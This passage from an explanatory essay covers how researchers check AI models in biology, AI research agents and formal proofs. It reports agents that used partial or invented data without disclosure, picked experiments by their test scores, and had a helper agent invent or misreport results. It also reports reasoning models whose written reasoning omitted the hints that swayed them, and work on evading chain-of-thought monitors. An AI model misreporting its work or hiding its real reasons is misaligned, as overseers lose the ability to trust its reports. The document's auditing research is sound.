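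One Evo 2 feature responded to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. It also responded to CRISPR spacers, fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence. When Brixi and colleagues replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences, the feature still responded. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. The feature could therefore mislead anyone using it to detect viruses, because it also responds to meaningless DNA placed where a spacer would be.

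In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It clearly marked the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated regions. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used Evo 2's representations directly scored 0.680, and geNomad, the best conventional tool, scored about 0.79. The feature's score is respectable given that it emerged without labels, but a biologist who only wants to find prophages has no reason to use it instead of geNomad.

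Brixi and colleagues also found the feature active in regions that geNomad had not marked, and they hope such features will help find unexplored biological systems. The benchmark gives a rough idea of how often such regions are viral. Lindsey and colleagues examined 305 regions outside the known prophages that at least two genome models had flagged. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only a weak viral signal, were other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral.

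The preprint's abstract says Evo 2 "autonomously learns" biological features. The version *Nature* published in 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, says it learns "representations associated with" them. The later wording fits the evidence better, since Goodfire describes its attempts to control Evo 2 through these features as early-stage.

### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

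In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire also claims to have found a disease marker inside Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and its chemical marks. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in blood from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to find the features that most influenced the model's diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of that influence, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

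This surprised the researchers, who had expected the chemical marks to matter most. They then built a simple logistic regression from fragment lengths alone, choosing 11 measurements out of 2,478 candidates, and tested it on 25 people from another cohort:

| Measurements used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment lengths | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Chemical marks | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
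| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire says that fragment lengths generalise better than the other markers, but the intervals overlap widely, so 25 people are too few to establish this. The regression did no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease data. The company says this may mean the marker is specific to Alzheimer's, though a classifier that fails on new data would give the same result.

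Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. For example, the fragments might differ only because staff stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood. The second cohort makes this less likely, unless its samples were collected with the same bias. No independent group appears to have checked the company's results.

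Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic report that a classifier built on Evo 2's representations separates disease-causing genetic variants from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.997. The work is still under peer review. According to *Interpretable variant effect prediction*, the explanations for the classifier's predictions come from probes, simple classifiers trained to detect known biological annotations, and a language model turns the results into prose. The probes can therefore detect only the kinds of disruption that researchers trained them to find.

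### Has anyone found an unsuspected error this way?

None of these studies of ESM-2, Evo 2 and Pleiades reports using a model's internal features to find an unsuspected error and then confirming it. Simon and Zou say their method might reveal spurious correlations, but they do not demonstrate this. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* advertises the ability to check whether a model's predictions rely on real biology or on artefacts in the data, but this is a product description, not a result.

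The Alzheimer's study comes closest to providing the kind of warning that monitoring needs, because the features revealed that the classifier relied on something its users had not expected. Nobody yet knows whether this is a shortcut or a discovery. The features cannot settle the question, but they suggest that the next step is to compare how each cohort handled the blood of patients and volunteers.

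The missing labels that Simon and Zou found were database errors that nobody had suspected, and the model was right. An outside source confirmed two of the errors. To find an error in the model the same way, researchers would look for a protein that activates the Nudix feature but has no Nudix motif according to any database or experiment. This seems feasible for well-studied motifs, but it would be much harder for an unnamed feature because nobody could say when it was wrong.

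### Objections and replies

Features that look meaningful can appear even in a network that has learned nothing. In a control similar to the 2018 randomisation test for attribution maps, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. These still had hundreds of features that matched particular types of amino acid. Such features reveal little about what a model has learned, since even random weights turn different amino acids into different numbers. But none of the features from the shuffled model matched a Swiss-Prot concept, which is good evidence that the concept features in the original model are not artefacts.

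Some critics doubt the models themselves. Several studies found that genome language models do no better than randomly initialised ones on most tasks, which would leave little in them worth interpreting. Lindsey and colleagues reply that those tests were too easy. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish viral from bacterial DNA, using representations from trained and random versions of each model, and scored them on the same scale as the prophage feature:

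| Model | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| GENERanno | 0.418 | 0.979 |
| megaDNA | 0.260 | 0.910 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.583 | 0.951 |

Two other models gained less from training. The results are convincing evidence in favour of the better genome models, but not of sparse autoencoders, because the classifiers used the whole representation.

A more basic objection is that the features depend on how the autoencoder was trained as well as on the model. In the two-neuron example, suppose that patterns A and B occur together, each at strength 1, so the neurons' activations are (0.4, 0.8). Describing this with two features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A larger dictionary could include a single feature for the combination, which would need a strength of only 0.89. The penalty therefore favors a feature for "A and B together" even though the network stores the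 two separately.

Training also starts from random numbers, so two runs may produce different dictionaries. For each layer, Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders with different settings and kept one. A feature that appeared in only one of the 20 would be weak evidence about ESM-2, so researchers should check that a feature recurs before treating it as part of the model.

Some patterns may not suit autoencoders at all. *Weird features in protein LLMs*, a forum post, suggests that a protein model represents a helix through a pattern that repeats every seven amino acids rather than through a single feature. A researcher would have to find all the relevant features to see the whole pattern. The post still recommends autoencoders, but alongside a method that compares the representations of different positions.

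### Labels from known biology

Most ways of naming features start from what biologists already know. Simon and Zou chose the autoencoder for each layer by how well its best features matched Swiss-Prot concepts, so they would have passed over one that captured less familiar patterns instead. The search for features in Evo 2 started from known properties of DNA. Arc Institute's online *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays Evo features that correspond to known genomic concepts. Existing catalogues of biological patterns are also incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one major database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025.

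Simon and Zou tried to look beyond catalogued biology by having Claude, a language model, describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins that activated them to different degrees. Claude then used the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature, and its predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the actual activations. But Claude worked from Swiss-Prot records, so its descriptions also drew on established biology.

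This bias matters more for monitoring than for discovery. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms, and an unlabelled feature can be a useful lead. Errors are harder to recognise because Swiss-Prot has entries for binding sites and zinc fingers but none for contaminated samples. In the retracted cancer study, human DNA mislabelled as bacterial inflated the counts. If a genome model had a feature for such DNA, researchers might leave it unlabelled among thousands of others or name it after a bacterial gene.

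Ranking features by their effect on the output avoids part of this problem. Goodfire did this with Pleiades, and an unexpected property came to the top of the list. Nine features are also few enough to examine one by one, whether or not they match a database. These were simple to interpret because the length of a DNA fragment is easy to measure. Interpreting less obvious features still depends heavily on experts, as *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* acknowledges about its own results.

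## AI research agents: checking written reasoning, logs and proofs

An AI research agent explains its work in plain English, whereas researchers have to extract an explanation from a protein model's internal numbers. The agent is a language model, a network that produces text, connected to tools for searching the web and writing and running programs. It can choose the data, run the analysis and draft the paper, so the explanation readers get is the agent's own account of what it did.

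The gull classifier made one kind of decision in a study that people had designed. An agent also makes the decisions those people used to make, such as which photographs to leave out, and any of these decisions can introduce a subtle error. But unlike a classifier, an agent leaves behind the code it ran and a log, which is a step-by-step record of its commands, messages and results. Anyone with access can compare these records with the paper.

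### What the finished papers left out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task that the underlying language models were unlikely to have seen in training, which was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They looked for four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks (the datasets used to compare methods), data leakage, choosing a flattering measure of success, and trying many methods but reporting only the one with the best test score.

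To detect leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test answers. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. The researchers found no sign that it had looked at the test answers, but in these runs it had used only part of the data or made up its own. Its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper, although the log of one run recorded that the reason was to speed up training.

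Other choices were arbitrary rather than biased towards better-looking results. Agent Laboratory picked the first four benchmarks on the list 82% of the time, however the list was ordered. Its choice of measure also depended on which one the instructions mentioned first.

The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only their test scores, so that the worst experiment had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst experiment before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

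Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported result, even if nobody intends it. Suppose five methods are each right 70% of the time, and a system tests each on a different 100 cases. Their scores will differ by luck alone, and the best of the five will score about 75% on average. A paper that reports only this method looks the same as an honest report of a method that is right 75% of the time.

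### Auditing with logs and code

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect the flaws. Their reviewer was another language model with written rules for each flaw, so the results do not show how well people would do. For each flaw, it judged 200 projects, half of them flawed:

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
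|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped a great deal, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both for agent-written research. Even with both, the reviewer caught 78% of the flawed projects but wrongly flagged about 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

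The test may also have been easier than a real audit. Some flaws rarely occurred in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. A flaw that leaves no trace in the log would be harder to find.

### Two papers judged by people who knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on human experts instead. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

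The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected to the first paper's hand-picked personality traits, a possibly circular measure and choices that seemed to have been made after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen found that the agent behind the second paper had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and made what he called "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could work.

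Both reviewers found these faults by reading the papers, without needing the logs. But they had spent months on the same questions, which few readers of a published paper have done. They also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The sample was also small, at two papers. A further run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

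The agents had already received much of this criticism. Each could ask a separate copy of the model to review its drafts, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance. One review included essentially the same objection as Nguyen's, that six failed statistics do not show that nothing works. The agent only added caveats instead of rethinking the study, so the criticism did not lead to the response that monitoring requires. The automated reviewers may also be worse at judging papers than they seem, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both papers.

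The logs still helped explain why the work was poor. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all of them before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing.

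### Whether written reasoning reports the real influences

A log shows what an agent did, but not always why. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a fluent account can seem more complete than it is. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of such reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether that influence was stated in the written reasoning.

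On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, after a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

A model can follow a hint like this without writing out any reasoning. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a fair guide to how it did a long calculation but a poor guide to a simple bias, such as a preference for the first items on a list. Luo and colleagues exposed that bias by shuffling the list, a test that works whether or not the agent mentions the bias. Other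 research has found that written reasoning can become less useful for monitoring as models change, so a good result for one model may not hold for the next.

### What a proof checker guarantees

As with the knot theorem, people can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. A computer can sometimes check it too, and Lean is a programming language in which people or models write proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. If a whole proof passes, with no added axioms and no gaps marked for later, the formal theorem is true given the standard axioms. This holds even if an opaque model wrote every line, because the guarantee comes from the checker.

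In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems and cover 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

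Selecting the successes from thousands of attempts doesn't make a checked proof less sound. How far to trust the unchecked proofs depends on how often the model produces a convincing argument that is wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and revised 14 more.

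Later checking seems to have been piecemeal. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

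Koskinen's question of who answers for a result also arises here. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in a smaller set of results, described in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But it called the 722 manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unchecked ones might have faults.

### What the checker leaves to people

A proof checker such as Lean cannot verify that a formal statement matches its author's intended meaning. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime in the code as any odd number. The proof is then trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean will accept it, and the theorem will still read "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Only a person who reads the definition will notice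 that the conjecture remains unproved.

The accompanying paper can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement with a faulty proof. The statement was that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

The faulty proof claimed that *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the translation passed Lean's check. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

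Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's best-known proof, which it announced in September 2026. The proof concerns whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down in a finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate, involving pressure, differs in both the bound and the argument for it. They say the Lean code does not verify the paper's proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

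According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the paper is like an unfaithful explanation of the code, and mathematicians who study it may be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. This is a worst-case limit, and it does not show how often translations fail in practice. People who only want to know whether a theorem is true can check just the final statement and the definitions it depends on. To learn why it is true, they need a readable argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the manuscript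 on one of his favourite problems.

### AI tools as judges of science

The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about the manuscripts and got the answer that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination". This answer is hard to interpret without knowing how often ChatGPT is right about such proofs. But editors and funders have so much to read that they will be tempted to rely on such tools.

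In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2026) warns that people may misinterpret these scores through a mistake she calls inference by false ascent. They take a measure built for one purpose, give it a more general name, and then use it for other purposes that the name seems to cover. For example, the journal impact factor began as a guide for librarians deciding what to buy, came to stand for "scientific impact", and was then used to judge individual researchers.

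Her main example is a set of models that predict whether a study will replicate, meaning that a repeat with new data will succeed. Their developers trained them on 96 psychology studies, and they correctly predicted the outcome for 65% to 78% of other studies. In the training data, a study was labeled a success if the team that repeated it judged that it had replicated, which was true of 39% of the studies. By another measure, whether the old and new data combined support the original claim, 68% succeeded.

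The measures can disagree about a single study. A small repeat study may find an effect as large as the original's but have too few participants for the result to be statistically significant. The team would probably record a failure, although the new data support the claim. The models might therefore be useful for predicting a team's verdict but unsuitable for deciding how much confidence to have in a finding, a use their developers also proposed. Lee wants scientific communities to keep debating what each tool is for and whether it is reliable for that purpose.

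Both agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made a related mistake. They used several automated reviewers, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. The agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, suggest that human reviewers, however imperfect, may be the best option. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a leading AI conference reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An automated reviewer may be more consistent, but it needs testing for each purpose. A clean result from Luo and colleagues' reviewer would mean only that it had not detected any of four particular flaws. An editor would still not know whether six failed attempts justify the conclusion that nothing can work.
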